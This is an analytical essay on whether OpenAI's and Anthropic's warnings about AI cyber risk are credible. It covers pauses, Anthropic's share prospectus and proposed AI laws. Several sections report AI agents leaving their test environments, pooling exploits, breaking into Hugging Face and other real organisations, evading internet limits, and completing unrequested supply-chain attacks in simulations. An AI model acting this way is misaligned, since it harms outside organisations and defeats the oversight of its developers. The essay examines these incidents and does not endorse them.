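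On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page one. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, wrote in a summary with the same title that they took no payment from OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. Few developers have given outsiders this much evidence about an embarrassing failure.

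However, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Agents had been using such message boards in training since May, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The agreement also did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The investigators did not see the company's report before publication and did not check its claims.

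The excluded weeks matter because OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments. One OpenAI team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. In early July the security team repaired some of the damage without understanding what the agents had been doing, and the tests resumed. OpenAI had warned the public about its models' hacking abilities but was not adequately prepared for them.

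### What the break-in proves about the danger

The intrusion is very strong evidence that AI agents can break into a working company without being told to. Hugging Face had security staff, whereas AISI's simulated network had no defenders. Hugging Face also reported the attack independently, while no victim of the espionage campaign that Anthropic described in 2025 did so. But one case doesn't show how well most companies would withstand such an attack.

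The break-in at another company makes it hard to argue that the developers simply invented the ability. A company seeking publicity might want people to think its model is powerful, but it would be unlikely to demonstrate that with a break-in it failed to notice for a week.

The incident does not prove that criminals can do the same. The main model was not available to customers, the agents most responsible used an exceptional amount of computing, and hundreds of them pooled their discoveries. A criminal with an ordinary account would have none of these advantages. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. Its agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data into a public dataset, but they were working alongside the stronger model. Evidence of what criminals can do has to come from cases such as those in Anthropic's September report.

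OpenAI tests hacking ability with fewer safeguards to measure the most a model can do, so the break-in also doesn't show how dangerous the models are with their safeguards on. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software surrounding the public product reduced the models' tendency to attack the test's infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It calculated that its monitoring system, had it been switched on, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

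These reassurances are weaker than they sound. The calculation used the monitoring that OpenAI had in August, after it had studied the incident and improved its monitors. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the result. A safeguard that stops an agent from exceeding its instructions could also do little to stop a criminal who gives it harmful ones.

Other developers also lost control of tests. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured tests since April, Anadolu Agency reported. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September. Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests.

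According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to record such incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the worst of them, or at least review the findings. Without that, the public learns mostly what each company chooses to disclose, and a company that looks hard for incidents will appear more dangerous than one that does not.

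### Two tests of whether Astra stays within bounds

OpenAI said that Astra was its best-behaved model so far. After the Hugging Face incident, the company designed a test that gave models an opportunity, as bait, to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the assigned tasks, which were the hardest in ExploitGym. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

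AISI got a very different result. The Next Web reported on 28 September that the institute had tested an early version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that other people will install, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked the models to carry out the attack, and its targets were outside their assigned task.

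AISI's percentages count completed attacks, so they depend on both how often a model tries and how often it succeeds. To illustrate with invented numbers, if GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the attack in half of the runs and completed one attempt in eight, while Astra attempted it in 35% of runs and completed five in six, the completion rates would be about 6.3% and 29.2%. Astra could therefore be more dangerous than its predecessor even if it attempts attacks less often.

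But Astra completed the attack in 29.2% of AISI's runs, so it must have attempted it in at least that many. Its perfect record in OpenAI's test did not carry over to AISI's simulation. OpenAI had built its test around the previous incident and trained Astra to respect security restrictions, so Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of misconduct more reliably than others. Because AISI's result comes from a simulation, it doesn't show how often Astra would attack a real company. It also doesn't show what Astra would do with the classifiers on.

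### The pauses as costly signals

OpenAI also delayed some of its development. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it cited the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for caution. It had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI wrote of "significant cost and delays" but gave no figure.

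This required more of OpenAI than a blog post would, but it is weaker evidence of the danger than it might seem. A company has to repair its systems after agents take control of one of its research clusters, whatever it believes about the wider risk. OpenAI also kept doing smaller-scale work, and it began releasing Astra within a month of first saying that the model might be Critical.

The pause was also partly an obligation under OpenAI's own framework, which requires a halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI restarted the large run four days before it officially labeled Astra Critical. It said the new safety requirements were in place by then, which may well be true, but only OpenAI judged whether it had met the condition.

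A second round of restrictions followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer, when OpenAI's agents probed US government sites.

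OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision looks like the strongest of the signals, since a company that cared only about sales would be reluctant to withhold a new flagship model over a problem customers had not yet seen.

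A purely commercial company might still have made the same decision. OpenAI could go on selling the existing Astra, so it lost only the extra revenue from an upgrade. An agent that ignores its limits is also a bad purchase for a bank or a hospital, and another break-in could have cost OpenAI far more than a delay. The decision is evidence that OpenAI took disobedient agents seriously, but it is weak evidence about the danger from criminals, which most of the earlier warnings were about.

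### Warnings from outside the laboratories

In June the agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, also issued a warning. They do not sell AI models, so the charge that such warnings are marketing does not apply to them. But agencies can gain budgets and authority from a threat, and if they rely on what developers tell them, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

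An open letter also urged organisations to use a "limited window" for defence. A signatory who sells AI models or security software may gain customers if readers act quickly, whereas a hospital's security chief mainly gets more work. A vendor's signature is therefore weaker evidence of urgency than a buyer's, unless the vendor provides data that others can check.

Whether there is a window does not depend on who signed, and the slow repair of open-source software was a good reason to hurry even if some of the people urging speed had something to sell.

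## Anthropic's share prospectus: what the warnings earned and cost

Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic had to describe the dangers of its models to potential investors. It published its registration statement, or Form S-1, on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. An S-1 contains a prospectus, in which a company describes its business, finances and risks. Investors can sue over important false statements or omissions, so companies tend to list every risk they can think of.

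For facts such as revenue, the threat of lawsuits makes the prospectus better evidence than a blog post. The prospectus is much weaker evidence that Anthropic considers a listed danger likely. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that risks take up 93 of the 335 pages, and that Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, considers sprawling lists common.

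### What Anthropic told investors

The most quoted warning in Anthropic's prospectus is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company was more specific about cyberattacks. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors people could use its models for malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, and that attackers had already used AI to find vulnerabilities and evade detection. Anthropic also said that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident.

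Anthropic also acknowledged weaknesses in staged release. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release takes judgement, and the company cannot guarantee that it will recognise every ability it should restrict. According to NDTV Profit's summary of the filing, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, attackers may get around Anthropic's classifiers, and staff may switch them off by accident. How carefully Anthropic verifies customers depends on how they buy access, which matters for any scheme that relies on vetting.

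The filing also repeats the company's account of the 2025 espionage campaign. Anthropic had more to lose from a false statement in the filing than from one in its original report, so the repetition makes the account slightly more credible.

Anthropic warned that its public positions on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, relaying Politico, mentions investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that affect employees. Anthropic cited the June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as an example of what could happen again, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

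Anthropic told investors that its warnings might provoke hostile rules, which is some evidence against the theory that it issues them to win favourable ones. But a list of risks covers only what might go wrong. If Anthropic also expected some laws to hurt its competitors more than itself, it had no reason to say so there.

### Revenue, losses and the listing

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter, according to the blogger Mowshowitz, who reviewed the filing at length. That works out to about $4.7 billion for the first quarter and $11.6 billion for the second.

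The company nevertheless reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half. About $72 billion of this came from revaluing mainly convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If a company borrows $1 billion this way and its shares then triple in value, the lender's claim may be worth about $3 billion. The company records the extra $2 billion as a loss, even though it has paid out no money. Most of Anthropic's loss therefore reflects its rising value, and Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the half-year at positive $3.9 billion.

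Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares opened at $111.50, valuing the company at about $2 trillion, but closed at just over $97. The closing price implies a value of roughly $1.75 trillion. At the offer price, Dario Amodei and his six co-founders held stakes worth nearly $150 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

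### Four commercial reasons to withhold Mythos

Critics have suggested several ways in which withholding Mythos Preview could have served Anthropic's business. In October, Amodei replied to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had questioned the company's commitment to safety. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he said that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months for safety. The Russian news report *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026) adds that Anthropic had originally planned to release it in February, though outsiders have only Amodei's word for that plan.

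Anthropic may have lacked the computing capacity to serve a model as large as Mythos Preview to everyone. Particle News reported in June that fast-growing demand had strained Anthropic's computing supply, and that the company was securing capacity from Amazon, Google and Broadcom and renting a large data centre tied to Elon Musk. The model's high price also suggests that it was expensive to run. Anthropic could afford more capacity, with about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June, but data centres take time to build.

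In June, Anthropic gave the public Fable 5 but kept the hacking abilities of the same underlying model for vetted users, as a company worried about attacks would. A shortage of computers would force a company to limit how much customers use a model, but it can't explain a restriction on hacking in particular, because a request for an exploit need not take more computing than any other programming request. A shortage could well explain part of the wait before June. Checking this would require comparing the dates on which new computers became available with the dates on which the safeguards passed their tests.

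Fortune (2026) wrote in April that withholding the model was unusual for a company preparing to sell shares, but could benefit it in the long run. People may want a product more when they can't have it, and the alarm among banks suggests that many of them would have liked access. However, a company that wanted to profit from scarcity would keep the price high while customers were waiting. Anthropic cut the price by more than half when it opened access in June, and it turned away companies controlled from China.

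The scarcity of Mythos Preview could also have helped sell other products. A bank that couldn't get it could still buy Claude Opus, and Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter when it announced Mythos Preview. The published totals don't show why customers bought. Internal sales records would be more useful, especially if they showed salespeople offering a place in the queue for Mythos Preview to customers who spent more on other models.

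**Protection against copying.** Withholding a model also hinders distillation, which means training a competing model on its answers. Amodei said in October that distillation was not a serious commercial threat to Anthropic, and that he was more worried that a copy might acquire the dangerous abilities without the safeguards. He would have had reason to say this whether or not distillation was a serious commercial threat.

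The choice of early users is better evidence that fear of imitation was not Anthropic's main motive. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had access from the start, although Anthropic tells investors that the major cloud providers compete with it through their own models. A company mainly afraid of imitation would be unlikely to start with them, unless it trusted its contracts to prevent copying. Such a company would also have reason to protect everything valuable about a model, including its ordinary programming skill, but anyone has been able to buy most of that skill from Anthropic since June.

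**Publicity before the share sale.** Anthropic was reportedly already preparing to list its shares when it announced Mythos Preview, and Fortune pointed out the connection three days later. But Fortune had first reported on the model weeks earlier, after blog posts about it were left, apparently by accident, in a publicly accessible data store. Amodei also says the model was ready in February. If so, a company that mainly wanted attention had little reason to wait until April to announce it.

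Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, and that the company wanted to sound as normal as possible. This suggests that Anthropic did not expect frightened investors to pay more. It could also mean that the company exaggerates when it speaks to the public and is more careful when lawyers are checking. Internal messages would be better evidence than the tone of a legal document, and a shareholder lawsuit might one day reveal some.

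### Warnings and money on one calendar

A critical blog post, techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, compares the dates of Anthropic's warnings with those of its product launches and fundraising. With revenue and valuations added, the calendar for 2026 looks like this:

| Date | Warnings and safety measures | Revenue, funding and launches |
|---|---|---|
| February | Safety policy revised; Mythos held back, by Amodei's account | Annualised revenue about $14 billion; valuation about $380 billion |
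| 7 April | Mythos Preview announced and withheld | Listing reportedly in preparation |
| Late May | | $65 billion raised at a valuation of about $965 billion; annualised revenue $47 billion |
| 1 June | | Draft S-1 submitted confidentially |
| 4 June | *When AI builds itself*, on AI that improves AI | |
| 9 June | | Fable 5 launched |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development | Opus 5.5 follows on 22 September |
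| 26 October | S-1 discloses a training delay | S-1 published |
| 19 November | | Shares listed |
| 30 November | Amodei announces the delay in an essay | Shares rise about 7% |

techtrenches.dev argues that every warning this year came next to a launch or a financing event, but concedes that it can't prove anyone timed them. Such coincidences are easy to produce. Imagine a company that has one launch or financing event every 30 days. The eleven days before and after each event, with the day itself, cover 23 of every 30 days. A warning issued at random then has about a 77% chance of falling within eleven days of an event, and three such warnings would all do so about 45% of the time. Some of the warnings in the table also had little to do with cyberattacks.

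The events may also have a common cause. A much better model attracts customers and investors and gives its developer more to warn about. Warnings and money would then rise together even if every warning was sincere and investors ignored them all.

Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and the listing, but its revenue grew about as fast. The valuation was about 27 times annualised revenue in February and about 21 times in late May. At the November offer price it was about 22 times, using third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. These rough ratios show no sign that investors paid more for each dollar of revenue after the Mythos warning, but they don't rule out that the warning helped by bringing in customers.

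The rise in the share price on 30 November is no better evidence. MSCI was adding Anthropic to its stock indexes that day, which obliged some funds to buy the shares, as techtrenches.dev acknowledges. Investors could also already have read about the training delay in the S-1 five weeks earlier.

### What caution cost

Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the four-month wait for Mythos. The lead shrank when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much revenue the wait cost.

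The cost to Anthropic of delaying Mythos depends heavily on whether customers bought later or left for good, as an invented example shows. Suppose that selling Mythos from February would have raised revenue in the first half of the year by 10%. By waiting, Anthropic would have given up about $1.6 billion. At a valuation of $965 billion, publicity that raised the company's value by only 1% would have been worth almost $10 billion to shareholders, far more than the lost sales. But if the delay permanently sent 1% of Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI, and investors kept valuing the company at the same multiple of revenue, shareholders would also lose almost $10 billion.

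Some safeguards also put customers off. Anthropic's policy of keeping Fable 5 traffic for 30 days is a problem for businesses with confidential records. Mowshowitz mentions the policy when discussing why growth slowed in the third quarter, along with stronger competition from OpenAI and users' dislike of several Opus models. Growth of 45% in three months is still very fast, so the safeguards can't have driven away most buyers.

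The June order, which kept Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks, was a more obvious loss. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War is a separate matter, because it began when the company refused to allow certain military uses of Claude. Government contracts provide less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, but the company warns that the dispute may lead commercial customers to delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection.

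The latest disadvantage for Anthropic is a delay in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the start for its next frontier model from November to January, at least six weeks later, and reassigned more than 100 employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

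techtrenches.dev objects that no outsider saw the original date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic went on launching products in the meantime. It nevertheless believes that Anthropic moved something, because the S-1 had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" and false statements there carry legal risk. This seems right. An independent evaluator working inside the company could confirm the dates if Anthropic allowed it to publish them.

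The delay is weaker evidence of caution than its length suggests, because it was partly meant to stop thieves from copying the model's parameters. Those parameters are among Anthropic's most valuable property, and even a company with no interest in public safety would want to protect them. Protecting them also benefits the public, since a thief could run the model without any classifiers.

### The promise to pause

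These delays were sacrifices that Anthropic chose at the time and could have ended whenever it liked. Its original safety policy went further. According to the newsletter *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models advanced faster than the necessary safeguards. One critic said that employees had often told him the policy bound them as Ulysses was bound to the mast, so that he could not steer towards the sirens.

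In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with a version that dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about the risks. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Calvin included this change among the complaints Amodei answered in October. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that Anthropic gave up a lot by making cautious choices, though he thinks other considerations forced those choices in several cases.

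If Amodei's dates are right, Anthropic dropped the promise in the same month that it began to hold Mythos back. The two decisions are compatible, since the promise was about training and the wait was about release. Dropping the promise both strengthens and weakens the wait as evidence. The wait is better evidence of what Anthropic's managers believed, because the company was no longer following a rule it had set itself. But by removing its most expensive commitment, Anthropic also made it easier to stop being cautious when caution loses it money.

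On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that it will admit embedded evaluators unilaterally, but will slow frontier AI development only if the rest of the industry does. It also says that it will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to build better AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead.

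A respectable argument for this position is that if one company stops while its competitors continue, the dangerous model may arrive only slightly later, from a developer that takes fewer precautions. But a company that simply wanted to stay ahead could make the same argument. The six-week delay shows that Anthropic will accept a small disadvantage on its own, though the February revision suggests that it is unwilling to commit to a large one.

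On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". The founders have the power to keep that promise, because they collectively control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Outside shareholders therefore can't force them to release a model early. The founders still have a financial reason to do so, because at the offer price, every 1% change in the share price changes the value of their stakes by about $1.5 billion.

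## The laws developers asked for, and who opposed them

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the regulation it supports could slow its growth relative to competitors (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). Its accusers expect the opposite. To decide who is right, we need to know what each proposed law required, which companies it covered, and which developers supported it.

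### Licensing and SB 1047

OpenAI made the first prominent request in May 2023, when Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. He gave no exact threshold, and said the rules should not hold back small companies, researchers or open-source projects working at a smaller scale. Developers of the most capable models would have borne the cost. Even with the exemption for smaller-scale work, licensing is close to the control of entry that Stigler described, because nobody could compete at the frontier without the agency's permission.

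Altman later turned against licensing. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". If licensing was a plan to protect OpenAI's position, he gave it up while the company was still among the leaders. He may have adjusted to a president who disliked regulation.

California's legislature passed a much more detailed bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire outside auditors every year, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". Critical harm included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage. Developers would have paid for the safety plans and audits. CSIS's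 *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the bill also placed duties on the auditors and on companies that provide computing power.

SB 1047 did not exempt open-weight models. The duty to shut a model down applied only to copies the developer still controlled, and anyone who spent more than $10 million on further training took over responsibility for the new version. But a company that released a model's weights remained responsible for cheaper modifications, which it could not see or stop. Developers of open models therefore had a legitimate reason to object, even though the bill exempted small developers.

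OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate such risks instead. Elon Musk supported it, although it would probably have applied to his company xAI. Anthropic's position changed, although Lansing writes that it publicly opposed the bill. In July 2024 it asked for amendments, including one that would have stopped the state from penalising companies before any harm had occurred. After legislators adopted several of its suggestions, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not formally endorse it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, partly because it did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

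Three of the largest developers opposed the bill, which they would have had little reason to do if strict rules mainly protected large developers. Anthropic's conduct is harder to interpret, because it was less hostile to the bill, but the amendment it wanted most would have made the law easier on every developer, including itself.

### SB 53 and later state bills

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 calculations. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the bill required these developers to publish their safety policies, disclose risk analyses, report security incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Companies of that size can meet these duties cheaply. The law does not stop anyone from publishing a model's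 parameters.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduced, Amodei says Anthropic had argued for a stronger version when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed up to comparable federal or European commitments.

SB 53 largely wrote into law what the leading developers already did. Three months before it passed, Amodei had argued for a similar national standard. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports him saying that Anthropic already published such information and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies. He wanted to make this compulsory because he thought companies might stop once their models became more powerful. Such a rule adds little burden for its supporters, but it hardly keeps anyone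 out of the market, since a new company has no such duties until it has half a billion dollars in revenue.

New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Anthropic supported Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act, which CSIS says requires incident reports within 72 hours.

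In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also backed two California bills on outside checks, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors. The protection from lawsuits was the more suspicious provision, since a developer could have gained a legal defence by paying for a certificate.

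By then Anthropic was telling states that disclosure was no longer enough. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local government relations, told WIRED that the most capable systems needed more than transparency and self-reporting.

### Anthropic's federal framework

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal law in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's plan for giving far more detail on how federal law would override state laws than on how to measure risks, set thresholds or assess models. On 9 September OpenAI went further and called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. A national law could be stricter than the state laws or simply replace them, so the call alone is weak evidence of whom OpenAI wanted to burden.

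Anthropic published its plan eight days after OpenAI's, along with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Amodei, its chief executive. He proposes regulating AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with compulsory testing and the power to block or reverse a release. He cites Mythos Preview as the most emblematic evidence that the risks are real. The cyber warning was therefore part of a case for legislation, as critics had said, although he made the connection openly.

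The plan, Anthropic (2026), covers developers that use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Its computing threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 53. Developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. They would also have to publish a risk report every six months and let an independent evaluator examine their models and criticise the report in public.

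The $500 million revenue threshold is higher than the $100 million Anthropic suggested in July 2025, which PPC Land reported in *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. A company trying to burden small competitors would have had no reason to raise it. Fernandez told WIRED it was hard to imagine a start-up reaching $500 million, though the magazine thought a handful of promising ones could, since a competitive model now costs billions of dollars to develop.

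Anthropic's framework listed several options for stopping a dangerous model without choosing one. An agency might forbid further releases itself, or it might have to sue first. Under the framework, Congress would override state laws only if it created a federal system at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic proposed. Companies that complied would still be liable for damage under state law.

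The framework's duties for developers do not mention open-weight models, but two would be harder to meet for a company that publishes its models' parameters. The agency could order a developer to restrict a model already in use, and such a company can't withdraw a model it has published. The risk assessment would take safeguards into account, which the company can't guarantee. The framework falls well short of the ban LeCun predicted in 2025, and it would exempt small publishers, but in practice the rules could be stricter for Meta than for Anthropic.

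Amodei called open source a "red herring" in a 2025 interview, saying he cared how good a competing model was, not whether its parameters were public. His proposals on China affect open models more directly. He wants the United States to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese companies' remote access to data centres, and act against distillation. These measures would burden some of Anthropic's competitors, including the Chinese publishers of open models, and Anthropic hardly at all. Amodei says the position has caused trouble with industry partners on whom Anthropic depends, but the measures are still a better example than the safety tests of rules that would handicap Anthropic's competitors.

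### The draft bill of October 2026

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic was quietly showing lawmakers a draft federal bill. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* summarises its terms. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the developers. The developers could pay the evaluators directly if the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it.

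The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other agency could act on its own. The bill would also override state laws on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

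Anthropic took the figures of 50 people and $1 billion from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that a company must assess and disclose. Anthropic's draft instead uses them to set how bad an imminent disaster must be before a judge may intervene, which is much more favourable to developers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did far less than $1 billion in damage, so under the draft the government could have stopped them only by convincing a judge that something far worse was about to happen.

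In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz collects safety advocates' reactions, most of them dismayed. Nathan Calvin objected that the draft appeared to stop states from suspending a dangerous model while making it extremely hard for the federal government to do so. A judge would also have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, pointed out that the draft was weaker than Anthropic's own June framework and so failed that framework's test for overriding state laws.

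Charlie Bullock, a specialist in AI law, was less hostile. He called Anthropic's proposal a reasonable safety bill and credited the company with proposing more than other developers had. But he found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, which gave officials more power to write rules and to shut down a model in an emergency. He also criticised Anthropic's proposal for not requiring auditors to have a government licence, because he expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering developers the cheapest and least troublesome inspection.

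The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because the FRONTIER Act was not especially strict by advocates' standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would also have overridden state laws for three years.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, answered the critics in a post reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said congressional offices had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He argued that some members of Congress would not vote for any law that left the states free to regulate, so a bill had to offer them something.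 He compared the override of state law to federal rules on nuclear safety and medical devices, and said it should be "narrow, even scalpel-like".

Cimino argued that the power to stop models is so great that courts should guard against its abuse, but he accepted that the standard for using it must not be so high that nobody ever could. He promised to revise the language on state laws and was open to changing the risk threshold. Amodei later agreed that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

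Cimino also wrote that the bill would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. If he is right, the government could still have issued its order against Fable 5 under the bill. His reading is hard to reconcile with the clause that bars every other agency from halting a model, and legislators would need to resolve this before voting.

Fear of arbitrary government is a plausible motive for the draft, since officials had taken Anthropic's best models off the market in June without a public explanation. Bullock conceded that someone who cares about safety might limit these powers if he didn't trust the president to use them responsibly. But Anthropic also had a commercial interest in making such an order difficult to issue. Either motive would explain the clauses, which would have protected OpenAI and Google just as well. So the draft is evidence that Anthropic sought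 lenient treatment for the leading developers, but it gives little support to the theory that the company wants strict rules to exclude competitors.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei took a much stricter position on 30 November. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out five principles for legislation, which Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, also describes:

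1. Developers would assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before releasing it.

2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block their training or release.

3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.

4. A much more capable new model could not help develop its successors for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

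5. The government could block models that passed certain levels of capability if their safeguards had not improved to match.

The fourth principle goes beyond what Anthropic does. Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days, with an exemption for safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). For the fifth, Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies may devote to AI research. He preferred to limit capabilities because that gives developers a reason to improve their safeguards.

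Under the new proposal, federal law would be a minimum that states could exceed, and companies that obeyed it would still be liable for damage. The proposal came about six weeks after the October draft and reverses its approach to state laws. The critics may have persuaded him, but the Democrats had also won both houses of Congress on 3 November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A lenient bill had become harder to pass, so Anthropic gave up less by asking for a strict one than it would have in September.

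Other politicians want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. It also describes Amodei's plan as more detailed and more restrictive than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

| Proposal | Which developers it covers | Who could stop a model | Where developers stood |
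|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing, 2023 | Those above an unspecified level of capability | A new agency, by withdrawing the licence | Altman proposed it and later rejected approval before release |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Over $100 million and 10^26 calculations for one model | A court, if the state sued | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed; Anthropic became mildly favourable |
| SB 53, 2025 | Over 10^26 calculations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Nobody | Anthropic supported; OpenAI wanted other commitments to count |
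| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Over 10^25 calculations, plus $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending | An agency or a court | OpenAI had its own plan |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Frontier developers | A federal judge, if catastrophe was imminent | Anthropic promised revisions |
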